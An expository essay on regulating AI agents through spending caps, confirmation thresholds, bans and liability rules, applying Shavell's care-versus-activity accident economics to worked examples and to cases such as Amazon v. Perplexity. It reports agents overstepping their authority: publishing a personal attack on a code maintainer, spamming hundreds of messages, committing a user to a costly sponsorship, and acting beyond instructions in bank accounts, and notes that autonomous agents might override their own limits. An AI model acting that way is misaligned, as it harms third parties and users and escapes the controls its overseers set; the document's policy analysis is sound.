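# Limiting how much AI agents do: caps, spending limits and confirmation rules between a ban and freedom from liability

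## Care levels and activity levels in the economics of accidents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as payments or messages, on someone's behalf. One way to regulate agents is to limit how much they do, for example by capping an agent's monthly spending or requiring a person to approve any payment above $100. A legislature could instead bar agents from acting on their own, free their users from liability, or change nothing and let injured people sue under ordinary accident law. Since 1980, economists of accident law have distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, and this distinction helps in comparing these policies.

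A chatbot returns text and leaves the person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent carries out the task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent as splitting a goal into smaller ones, picking tools such as a web browser or a payment service, checking the results and carrying on. An agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference may compare airlines, enter the card details and complete the booking before anyone looks at the screen again.

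An ordinary purchase shows who the parties are. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets the company's agents pay without access to the customer's card details. Suppose a subscriber tells an agent to replace a broken kettle. The agent finds one, and the subscriber reviews the item, the total and the card, then passes a security check before the money moves, as described in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The subscriber is the user, OpenAI is the developer, and the wallet, the card network and the shop are platforms. If the kettle never arrives, the user might tell the agent to follow up, and the agent might publicly accuse a different trader with a similar name of fraud, causing that trader to lose $400 of orders. The trader is a third party,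 meaning someone who is harmed by an agent and has no contract with its user or its developer.

The kettle example is invented, but agents have made this type of error. Yao recounts a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had reportedly left it free to blog and had not read the post. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to iMessage. It sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts.

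Sometimes the loss falls on the user. In another of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Users like Heyneman chose to run an agent and could weigh the risk beforehand, so they are more like customers than like the bystanders with whom the economic theory starts.

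A large number of actions can be a burden even when no single one does much damage. On 24 November 2026, Meta launched Muse in Britain, a personal agent that makes restaurant reservations, among other things. Within a week, restaurants were reporting trouble with automated enquiries by telephone and online, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). Improving how each agent behaves would only partly solve this problem. It is not limited to Muse, and nobody has published comprehensive figures on its scale.

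### Negligence and strict liability

When an injured stranger sues, a court can apply one of two basic rules. Under the negligence rule, the injurer pays only if they took less than the required level of care, called due care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful they were. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, that negligence is the dominant rule in practice. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

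American courts have a cost-benefit test for due care known as the Hand formula. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes conduct as negligent if the expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it causes) is greater than the cost of the precautions that would have avoided it. Suppose that for the user with the kettle, a quick look at what the agent is about to post costs $1 of time per task and cuts the chance of a $400 loss from 2% to 0.5%. The look saves $6 in expected harm, so a user who skips it is negligent. A slower check that costs $2 more and lowers the chance to 0.4% saves only another 40 cents, so a user who skips it is not negligent.

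A court needs to observe only the harm under strict liability, but under negligence it must also work out what care would have been best and find out what care the injurer took.

It is unsettled whether strict liability or negligence will govern agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that makers of defective products usually face strict liability, while providers of services are usually judged under negligence. The more autonomous an agent becomes, the more it resembles a service, and on that view negligence may be the better fit, perhaps combined with vicarious liability (the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work). If courts apply negligence to agents, they will also bring in a weakness of that rule that economists have known about for more than four decades.

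### How carefully one drives and how much

The economist Steven Shavell examines this weakness in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), using driving as his main example. Suppose that drivers who take due care are never liable, but that even careful driving occasionally injures a pedestrian. A driver deciding whether to go out will weigh the pleasure of the trip against the trouble of driving carefully, but will ignore the small extra chance of hitting somebody, because the pedestrian would bear the loss. People therefore drive too much, and some go out "on a mere whim". Under strict liability, the same driver expects to pay for every injury, and so goes out only when the trip is worth more than the expected damages.

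The care level, x, is how much someone spends on precautions each time they do an activity. The activity level, z, is how many times they do it. Courts applying the negligence rule consider the care level but ignore the activity level.

Shavell's later survey puts the argument in a compact form. Let b(z) be the benefit that a person gets from doing something z times. It rises with z, but by less and less. Each repetition costs x in care and carries a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h to a stranger; more care lowers p, again with diminishing returns. One repetition therefore costs everyone together x + p(x)h, and the social aim is to maximise

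b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

Care can be settled first. Whatever z may be, the total is highest when x + p(x)h is lowest, and x* is the care level that achieves this. The best activity level, z*, then satisfies

b′(z*) = x* + p(x*)h,

where b′(z) is the marginal benefit, the gain from one more repetition. People should go on until the next repetition is worth just what it costs, with the stranger's expected loss in the bill.

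Strict liability produces this outcome without requiring courts to know x* or z*. On each occasion, the injurer pays for the care and, on average, p(x)h in damages, so the injurer's costs and benefits match society's.

Under negligence, suppose that courts set due care at exactly x*. The injurer has no reason to spend more, since x* already removes the risk of having to pay. Spending less would make the injurer liable, at a cost of x + p(x)h per repetition. By the definition of x*, that sum cannot be less than x* + p(x*)h, so it is more than x* alone. The injurer takes due care, and the rule has done half its work. Accidents still occur at the rate p(x*), though, and strangers bear them. What the injurer now maximises is b(z) − zx*, which means stopping only where

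b′(z) = x*.

The term p(x*)h no longer appears. Marginal benefit falls as z rises, so a person who continues until it has dropped to x*, rather than to x* + p(x*)h, does the activity too often. With no liability, the cost of care also drops out because the injurer takes no care, and the injurer continues until another repetition adds no benefit, where b′(z) = 0.

To get these results, Shavell assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and cannot contract with each other, and that damages equal the harm. He also ignores the cost of running the courts. The formula also assumes that expected harm rises in proportion to z. This fits driving better than software, since an agent can send hundreds of unwanted messages in a single episode, as Boyd's did. According to Shavell, a different relation between activity and harm would change the numbers but not the direction of the result.

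### The kettle example in numbers

This example uses invented figures and assumes that the user often has tasks like the kettle. Handing z tasks a month to the agent gives the user a benefit of 10z − 0.05z² dollars. The marginal benefit is 10 − 0.1z, so the first task is worth almost $10, the fiftieth about $5 and the hundredth nothing. An error costs a stranger $400, and the user can choose among three levels of care.

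| Care per task | Error rate | Expected harm per task | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| $1 | 0.5% | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| $3 | 0.4% | $1.60 | $4.60 |

The best level of care is the quick look, which costs $1. Under strict liability, a user faces a cost of $3 a task, sets 10 − 0.1z equal to 3, and delegates 70 tasks. Under negligence, the user spends the same $1 a task to avoid liability, sets 10 − 0.1z equal to 1, and delegates 90. A user with no liability does not look and delegates 100.

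| Policy | Tasks per month | User's benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm to strangers | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability | 70 | $455 | $70 | $140 | $245 |
| Negligence | 90 | $495 | $90 | $180 | $225 |
| No liability | 100 | $500 | $0 | $800 | −$300 |

The 20 tasks that the user does under negligence but not under strict liability are worth $40 to the user, but they take $20 of care and do $40 of expected harm, so they leave society $20 worse off. The user is still better off under negligence, coming out $405 ahead while strangers lose $180. Under strict liability the user pays the strangers' losses and keeps $245. Shavell's measure of welfare adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them, so the two rules differ by only $20. A reader who cares about the stranger for the stranger's own sake will find the gap larger.

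By that measure, carelessness does far more damage here than doing too many tasks. Moving from no liability to negligence gains $525, and correcting the number of tasks adds only $20 more. But the second figure is sensitive to the harm that remains after due care. If the loss from an error doubles to $800, $1 is still the best level of care, but strict liability now gives 50 tasks and $125, while negligence still gives 90 tasks and only $45. The gap between the two rules grows from $20 to $80. When marginal benefit falls in a straight line, this gap grows with the square of the remaining expected harm. How much the number of tasks matters therefore depends heavily on how often a well-supervised agent still goes wrong and how much damage it then does.

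Courts could try to make up for their lack of control over activity levels by demanding more care. In the 1980 article, Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the ideal legal standard is somewhat above x*. The extra care reduces accidents a little and makes each repetition more expensive, so people do the activity less. The care options in the kettle example are too coarse for this to work. If courts demanded the $3 check, a user who complied would stop at 70 tasks, which is the right number, but the expensive check would achieve almost nothing and net welfare would be $133. The user would do equally well to ignore the standard, spend $1 on care and pay damages, since that also costs $3 a task, and the negligence rule would then work as strict liability.

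If developers paid instead of users, the effect could still reach users through prices, as Shavell's taxi example shows. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers have no liability costs, so competition keeps fares down to the cost of the ride and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected losses to pedestrians and demand falls. Similarly, if a developer charged by the task and paid for both the $1 of care and its agent's errors, it would have to charge $3, and its users would stop at 70 tasks. If it charged a flat monthly fee, liability would raise the fee and perhaps deter some people from subscribing, but it would not limit subscribers' use, because each additional task would be free.

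### When the stranger's activity matters too

In the calculation above, only the user can affect the risk, but in practice potential victims can affect it too. A trader decides how much business to do online, and a restaurant decides how many tables to offer through a booking site. Some of the British operators in Business Quarter's account have begun to reconsider their reliance on digital booking, which in the model's terms is a victim cutting back on an activity.

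Shavell extends the formula to cover this. The victim chooses a care level y and an activity level t, and gets a benefit v(t). Doubling either side's activity doubles the number of encounters, so expected harm is ztp(x, y)h, and society now wants to maximise

b(z) + v(t) − zx − ty − ztp(x, y)h.

Neither negligence nor strict liability leads both drivers and pedestrians to choose the right levels of care and activity. Under negligence, drivers take due care but drive too much. Pedestrians bear their own losses, so they cross carefully and walk a sensible distance given the amount of traffic. Strict liability alone would give pedestrians no reason to take care, because they would always be compensated. In his model, Shavell therefore adds a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Drivers then take due care and drive the right amount. Pedestrians cross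 carefully but walk too much, because a careful pedestrian never bears a loss. Shavell describes the choice between the rules as one of "the lesser of two evils", and it depends on whose activity is more important to control.

It is natural to think that a cleverer rule would do better. Shavell proves that none can, as long as what the injurer owes depends only on the victim's loss and on how careful the two sides were. The proof is short. Suppose both sides take the best care, and let q be the average amount that a rule makes the injurer pay the victim per encounter. The expected harm per encounter is p(x*, y*)h. An injurer compares the benefit of one more repetition with x* and with q for each encounter it brings, so the injurer picks the right z only if

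q = p(x*, y*)h.

The victim, for one more unit of activity, bears y* and whatever part of the harm the injurer does not pay for, which is p(x*, y*)h − q per encounter. The victim picks the right t only if that remainder is the whole harm, and this requires

q = 0.

Both equations can hold only if accidents do no harm. A liability rule only moves money between the injurer and the victim, so it cannot make both of them bear the same loss.

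Breaking that link solves the problem. In a footnote to the survey, Shavell describes one method, in which injurers pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bear their own losses. Each side then faces the full cost of an accident, so both choose the right levels of care and activity, but victims go uncompensated. The 1980 article mentions another method, which keeps the negligence rule and adds a tax on the injurer's activity. In the kettle example, the tax would be $2 a task, equal to the expected harm that negligence leaves out, and the user would stop at 70 tasks. Both methods use a tool from outside liability law, as would a direct limit on quantity.

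Shavell uses the theory to explain why the law has what he calls pockets of strict liability, for ultrahazardous activities and for keeping wild animals. In those pockets the injurer's activity is easy to single out and carries a real risk, while victims are going about their normal lives and nobody would want them to stop. Much of this reasoning applies to AI agents. Running an agent is a distinct activity, and having a telephone number or a small shop's website is very ordinary conduct. Whether the remaining risk is large enough to justify strict liability depends on error rates, and the answer may well differ between an agent that reorders kettles and one that publishes accusations. However, *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a law review article, accepts that strict liability gives injurers the best incentives over both how careful they are and how much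 they do, but still finds that the conduct of victims, who can be careless or expose themselves needlessly, favours negligence.

### Why courts seldom ask how much is too much

An obvious objection is that if negligence fails because courts consider only care, they could also consider how much people do, and hold a driver negligent for driving too far. Shavell treats this as a question that logically comes before the rest of the analysis, and agrees that including activity in the standard would in principle remove the problem. But courts seldom do this. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* observes that in a typical driving case, courts examine whether the driver took reasonable precautions, not whether the mileage was socially desirable.

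Part of the difficulty is that a court may struggle to learn how many miles somebody drives in a year, or how far a pedestrian walks. The harder part is that to say a person drove too much, a judge has to know how much driving would have been right, which depends on what each trip was worth to the person who took it. Judging whether somebody braked in time requires much less information. Shavell finds some support for this explanation in the old doctrine of "coming to the nuisance", which concerns people who move next door to an existing nuisance and then complain of it. Moving there is an activity, separate from the care one takes after arriving, and courts do consider it, apparently because they can easily see that it was a bad idea.

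The same gap exists for anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care. Shavell's examples are how often a driver checks the mirror and how much a firm invests in safety research. For AI agents, another example might be how often a user reviews what the software has done.

AI agents make activity easier to measure because software can keep records. Yao bases a liability scheme on the interaction log, a timestamped trace of instructions, tool calls and outputs. With such a log, a court could count exactly how many tasks a user delegated, which it could never do with a pedestrian's walks. But the log does not record what each additional task was worth to the user, and without that a judge cannot tell how many tasks the user should have delegated. Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law could still regulate activity levels.

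### Four ways to limit an agent

A limit set in advance avoids the inquiry after an accident, but someone still has to decide how high to set it. Four such limits, or activity-level controls, come up repeatedly in discussions of agents.

- A per-transaction cap is the largest amount that an agent may commit in one action.
- A spending limit is the largest total that an agent may commit in a period, such as a month.
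- A confirmation threshold is the amount or type of action above which a human must approve before the agent proceeds.
- A scope restriction is a list of the merchants, tools or kinds of action open to an agent.

Spending limits, per-transaction caps and confirmation thresholds affect different parts of the formula. A spending limit is closest to a limit on z, although z is measured in tasks rather than dollars. A per-transaction cap mostly reduces h, the size of a single loss. A $1,000 cap would have blocked the Davos sponsorship but allowed any number of kettle purchases. A confirmation threshold partly limits how much the agent does, and is partly a form of care because the person who approves an action also checks it.

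These controls are already part of the debate over responsibility. Yao would consider holding a developer or tool provider liable for the Davos commitment if the agent could negotiate with no spending cap, no limits on its authority and no confirmation step for large sums. According to the Deccan Chronicle, OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, wants providers to give customers meaningful control over how much autonomy their assistants have.

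In the example, a ban leaves the user and the strangers together at $0, and freedom from liability leaves them at −$300. Seventy careful tasks would leave them at $245, but no legislature or platform can see the user's benefit curve to work out that number of tasks. The remaining questions are what options lie between a ban and freedom from liability, and how close a rule can come to $245 when whoever writes it doesn't know that 70 is the best number.

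## The case for barring autonomous agents

One reason for a ban is that lawmakers can adopt it even if they cannot tell whether a user should delegate 70 tasks or 90. The researchers who have called for a ban give a different reason. They argue that people lose control as software becomes more autonomous, and that past a certain point people should not give up any more control.

### Five levels of autonomy

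Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They collected product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and case studies, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how increasing autonomy, on a five-level scale, affects each value.

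| Level | What the AI model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which branch the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing fixed in advance |

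An agent that buys kettles with tools its developer supplied belongs on the fourth level.

Many of the risks grow with each level of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's mistake is a wrong sentence on a screen. At the tool-call level it can lead to the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent one error leads to the next. Security changes most at the highest level, where an agent that writes its own code can open breaches its developer never foresaw. On the first four levels, the developer controls what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block contact with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues add that actions that are harmless individually may do damage in combination, and that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right.

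They also doubt that limits would hold at the fifth level, because an agent free to write and run code might override them. This is a serious problem for anyone who prefers caps to a ban. A spending limit inside the agent's software would offer little protection if the agent could rewrite it. A limit that a card network enforces is safer, since the agent would have to break into the network to change it.

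Supporters of a ban cite a false alarm in 1980 as a warning. American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. The alarm ended only because people compared one warning system with another.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a narrower ban than their paper's title suggests. They would still permit semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, and they want reliable ways to override agents, clear boundaries, and methods for checking that agents stay within them. Some people reply that a machine with general human-level intelligence would have to be fully autonomous, and that such a machine could help end hunger or slow climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that humans should keep some control of such a machine if anyone builds one, because they see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would offset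 its harms.

They give no accident rates for the five levels. They reason from known faults of language models to conclude that risk rises with autonomy, and they accept that some benefits, such as help for people with disabilities, rise too.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar position using a different scale. Systems at the lowest level pursue objectives that people set, those at the second adapt to changes around them, and those at the third develop their own objectives. They would bar third-level systems that lack responsible human oversight. Their most serious argument is that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. They also oppose any expiry date for the ban, because some of their 12 arguments would be just as valid in a century.

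### When zero is the best number

Shavell's model gives a test for these arguments. If even the first task is not worth its care plus its expected harm, no later one can be, and the best number of tasks is zero. In symbols, a ban is right when

b′(0) ≤ x* + p(x*)h.

The kettle agent is far from meeting this condition. Its first task is worth almost $10 and costs $3. With every other figure unchanged, the loss from an error would have to rise from $400 to $1,800 before the first task stopped being worthwhile.

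A ban can be better than the available alternatives even when the ideal number of delegated tasks is above zero. Suppose that an error costs a stranger $1,200. The best number of tasks is then 30, which leaves society $45 a month better off. Under a negligence rule, however, the user delegates 90 tasks and society loses $135. A ban gives up the $45 gain but avoids the $135 loss. In this example, a ban is better than negligence whenever an error costs more than $900. A ban therefore makes sense for fairly harmful agents if nobody can set a sensible limit and strict liability is unavailable or ineffective.

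Very large losses make strict liability ineffective. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per task of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10,000 a task. A user with only $50,000 to lose would face an expected cost of 5 cents a task. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to any developer worth less than $10 billion. If the possible loss has no upper bound, the expected harm may be infinite, in which case no benefit from a task such as booking flights could outweigh it.

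The strength of this argument for a ban depends on what the agent can access. An agent that buys kettles with a card cannot spend more than the card allows, though its messages can cause other kinds of harm. An agent that writes and runs code on other people's systems has no such limit. The economic case for a ban is therefore strongest for agents at the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, and much weaker for the agents most people use to shop.

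### The banks' closed door

Some companies already bar agents from particular places or actions. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab stop third-party agents from moving customers' money but let them read account information. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week.

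The banks fear unauthorised transactions and financial losses, according to Sunil (2026) in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*. They have some grounds for this. In the Axios report *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported that unvetted agents were already inside American bank accounts and that Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk. Unnamed sources said some of these agents attempted actions that did not appear to come from the user's instructions, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026).

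Schwab's customer terms reinforce its block. Schwab normally guarantees customers against losses from unauthorised activity, but not against losses that result from sharing login details or giving access to a third-party app that is not a Schwab partner. It treats a firm or app that gains access this way as a person the customer has authorised. A customer whose agent gets past the block therefore bears the loss.

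### Amazon and the Ninth Circuit

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep an agent out of the Amazon store. The agent is the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, and it can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its agents could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon based its suit on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

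In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August, the appeals court overturned the injunction.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. A law firm's account, WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), describes how the assistant works. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, and the assistant carries it out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers,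 with the assistant's help, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute punishes a person. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court as writing that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminals. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling.

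Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September.

The ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit agents. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. That power matters in practice, as the hiQ case cited by Ropes & Gray shows. hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn, won on the hacking statute in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction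 against hiQ.

A ban by contract, however, binds a site's customers, as Amazon's terms do. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, therefore asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. He worries that if more websites set up such barriers, people may expose themselves to legal claims without realising it. He also grants that a site has good reasons to want legal backing when it refuses entry, since it must be able to repel hostile attacks.

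### What a ban gives up, and what it drives elsewhere

The most obvious drawback of a ban is that it stops safe uses along with dangerous ones. In the kettle example, it loses the $245 a month that 70 careful tasks would produce. The banks reduce this loss by letting agents read balances, so their rule is as much a scope restriction as a ban. Mitchell and colleagues reduce it by allowing everything below their fifth level.

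A ban may also push people towards tools with less supervision. Customers had generally given their login details to the agents that banks found in accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). An agent with the customer's password can do almost anything the customer can. The brokerage Robinhood instead lets agents use special accounts with separate funds, limits and a kill switch, though the customer carries the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

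A small amount of this displacement can cancel the safety gain. Suppose a ban ended 52 of the 70 careful tasks, and the user gave the other 18 to an agent that nobody checks. At the 2% error rate, those 18 tasks would cause $144 of expected harm, slightly more than the $140 from all 70 careful ones. It is unclear whether real users behave this way. Schwab's blocked logins show that some customers keep trying, but not how many gave up or how many would have used a supervised route if the firm had offered one.

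The Ninth Circuit's ruling may make displacement harder to see. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers not to connect their own servers directly to the sites their agents visit. An agent built this way works through the user's own browser, and if it isn't labelled, the shop may have trouble telling it from the user.

### Defining "autonomous"

A general ban also needs a definition that an inspector can apply. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, an agent that writes a ten-line program to compare air fares has reached the forbidden level, while one that can empty a bank account with ready-made tools has not. They limit the ban to code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt the air-fare program, but the inspector would then have to judge whether the constraints were tight enough.

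Adewumi and colleagues' test is no easier to apply. One could say that Heyneman's agent formed a new objective when it agreed to the Davos sponsorship, or that it chose a bad way to reach the old one, but the user owed the money either way.

The banks avoid this problem because their rule is about an action. A bank needs to decide only whether outside software is trying to move money, not how the software reached its decision. Such software is still hard to detect when it logs in with the right password, and Schwab can count only the attempts it catches.

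### Whether limits would last

Supporters of a ban can reply that a limit may be sensible when set and worthless a year later. A company under pressure to sell can raise a $100 threshold to $150 and then to $500, and no single increase will look important. Lifting a ban, however, is one visible decision that opponents can contest.

Recent history supports part of this argument. In February 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back agents that buy things autonomously, because such an agent could drain an account. By 2026 payment companies were competing for this business. Visa was building its agent payment system into OpenAI's models, and Mastercard had released a rival system with some 30 other companies, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* OpenAI expects to loosen the purchase review in its wallet.

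Companies' self-imposed bans face the same pressure. Schwab has backed Nevis, a firm that wants agents to move money and act on accounts. InvestmentNews' *Schwab joins Fidelity in credential-sharing crackdown; Pontera escalates Fidelity blame* describes Schwab's read-only rule as holding "for now". A statute would be harder to undo, but one against autonomous agents in general could not simply copy the banks' rule, which works because each bank controls its own accounts and has one action to forbid.

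## The case for relieving users of liability

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents because people would lose control of them. The same loss of control could also support letting people run such agents but having the developer pay when the software makes a mistake. Users would owe little or nothing because they could not have prevented the mistake.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, explains why users have little control. An agent works out its own route to a goal, so the same instruction can lead to different actions, and the reasons for a mistake are hard to reconstruct. To decide whether a user was negligent, a court considers whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. The user who asked an agent to chase up a missing kettle could hardly have foreseen that it would accuse another trader of fraud.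 Perhaps the user should have written a clearer instruction, or the developer should have built an agent that can handle a vague one.

Developers can also do more to prevent errors, because improving the model protects every user's tasks, while a user's quick check protects only one. Developers can spread the losses too. In the kettle example, a careful user still causes one $400 error in every 200 tasks on average, and a developer could cover these errors by charging all its users $2 a task. Insurance could spread the losses just as well if users were liable, so this argument is weaker than the other two.

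Some companies already protect their users voluntarily. Microsoft promised to defend paying customers whom copyright owners sue over material that its AI software generates. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that such a promise attracts customers and commits the company to avoiding infringement, since the company now pays for infringement. The statutory limits on cardholders' losses from unauthorised payments are a precedent in consumer law.

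### Driverless cars and the interface scale

Britain has relieved users of liability while a self-driving car is driving itself. According to interface, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 protects the person in the car from civil claims. An insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was best able to prevent the crash, such as the manufacturer or a software company. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives similar protection for criminal offences that result from how the car drives. Responsibility can return to the human if the car hands back control with enough warning.

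Interface proposes a similar shift for AI agents, based on five levels of autonomy. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can access outside tools and websites. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user stays mostly liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to developers. At level 5, the agent decides and acts almost alone, and developers carry most of the liability. Interface also thinks level 5 agents may be dangerous enough to justify strict liability.

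Whether strict liability suits a level 4 agent would depend on its built-in checks, such as a restricted set of websites or a requirement that the user approve each payment. These scope restrictions and confirmation thresholds would therefore affect who pays for the agent's errors as well as what it may do. Interface expects developers to respond by building agents with more points at which a user can step in.

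The comparison with cars has weaknesses, several of which interface acknowledges. A self-driving car needs authorisation before it can go on British roads, whereas nobody authorises AI agents, so users have to judge which ones are safe. Self-driving cars were also not yet in use in Britain when interface published its brief in April 2025, so there was little evidence on how well the liability rules work. And if less control always meant less liability, users might run the most autonomous agents carelessly, believing themselves "off the hook". Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty to choose and oversee their agents with care.

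Shavell's distinction between care and activity makes this last objection more precise. As an agent becomes more autonomous, its user has less control over how it does each task but still decides how many tasks to give it. Similarly, a passenger in a self-driving car cannot steer but decides whether to make the trip. A user has even more influence over quantity than a passenger does, because one person can give an agent a hundred tasks in a short time.

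### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is making developers liable through its law on defective products. Consumers have had rights under this law since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), extends the law to software, including AI.

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as a manufacturer under the directive. It must compensate people if a defect injures them, causes them psychological harm or destroys data they do not use for work. The victim does not have to prove fault, and the company cannot exclude this liability in its terms. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, adds that the directive covers damage to property of any value.

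However, the directive does not cover lost money, and many shopping-agent errors cost people only money. Neither the trader who lost $400 of orders nor Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, could claim under it. ActuIA contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

A victim must also show that the product was defective. It is unclear whether an agent that makes an error in one task out of 200 is defective if no developer can do better. If courts decide it is not, strangers will bear the harm that remains after due care, as they do under negligence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving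 that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Finland does not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

The directive also does not release users from liability. It preserves claims under national law that rest on something other than a defect, so a third party may still be able to sue a careless user for negligence. The directive gives some victims someone else to sue, but it does not go nearly as far as the British approach to self-driving cars.

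Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial update can bring an existing product under the directive, so older agents may not stay exempt for long.

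The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue the businesses and people who use AI. De Chiara and colleagues describe it as creating a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damage. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back.

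### How a price can replace a user's liability

Users who are not liable for harm can still choose the right number of tasks if the price of each task includes the cost of the harm it is likely to do. The taxi fares and the $3 price per task in the kettle example both worked this way. Shavell proves the result for sellers in a competitive market whose products injure strangers.

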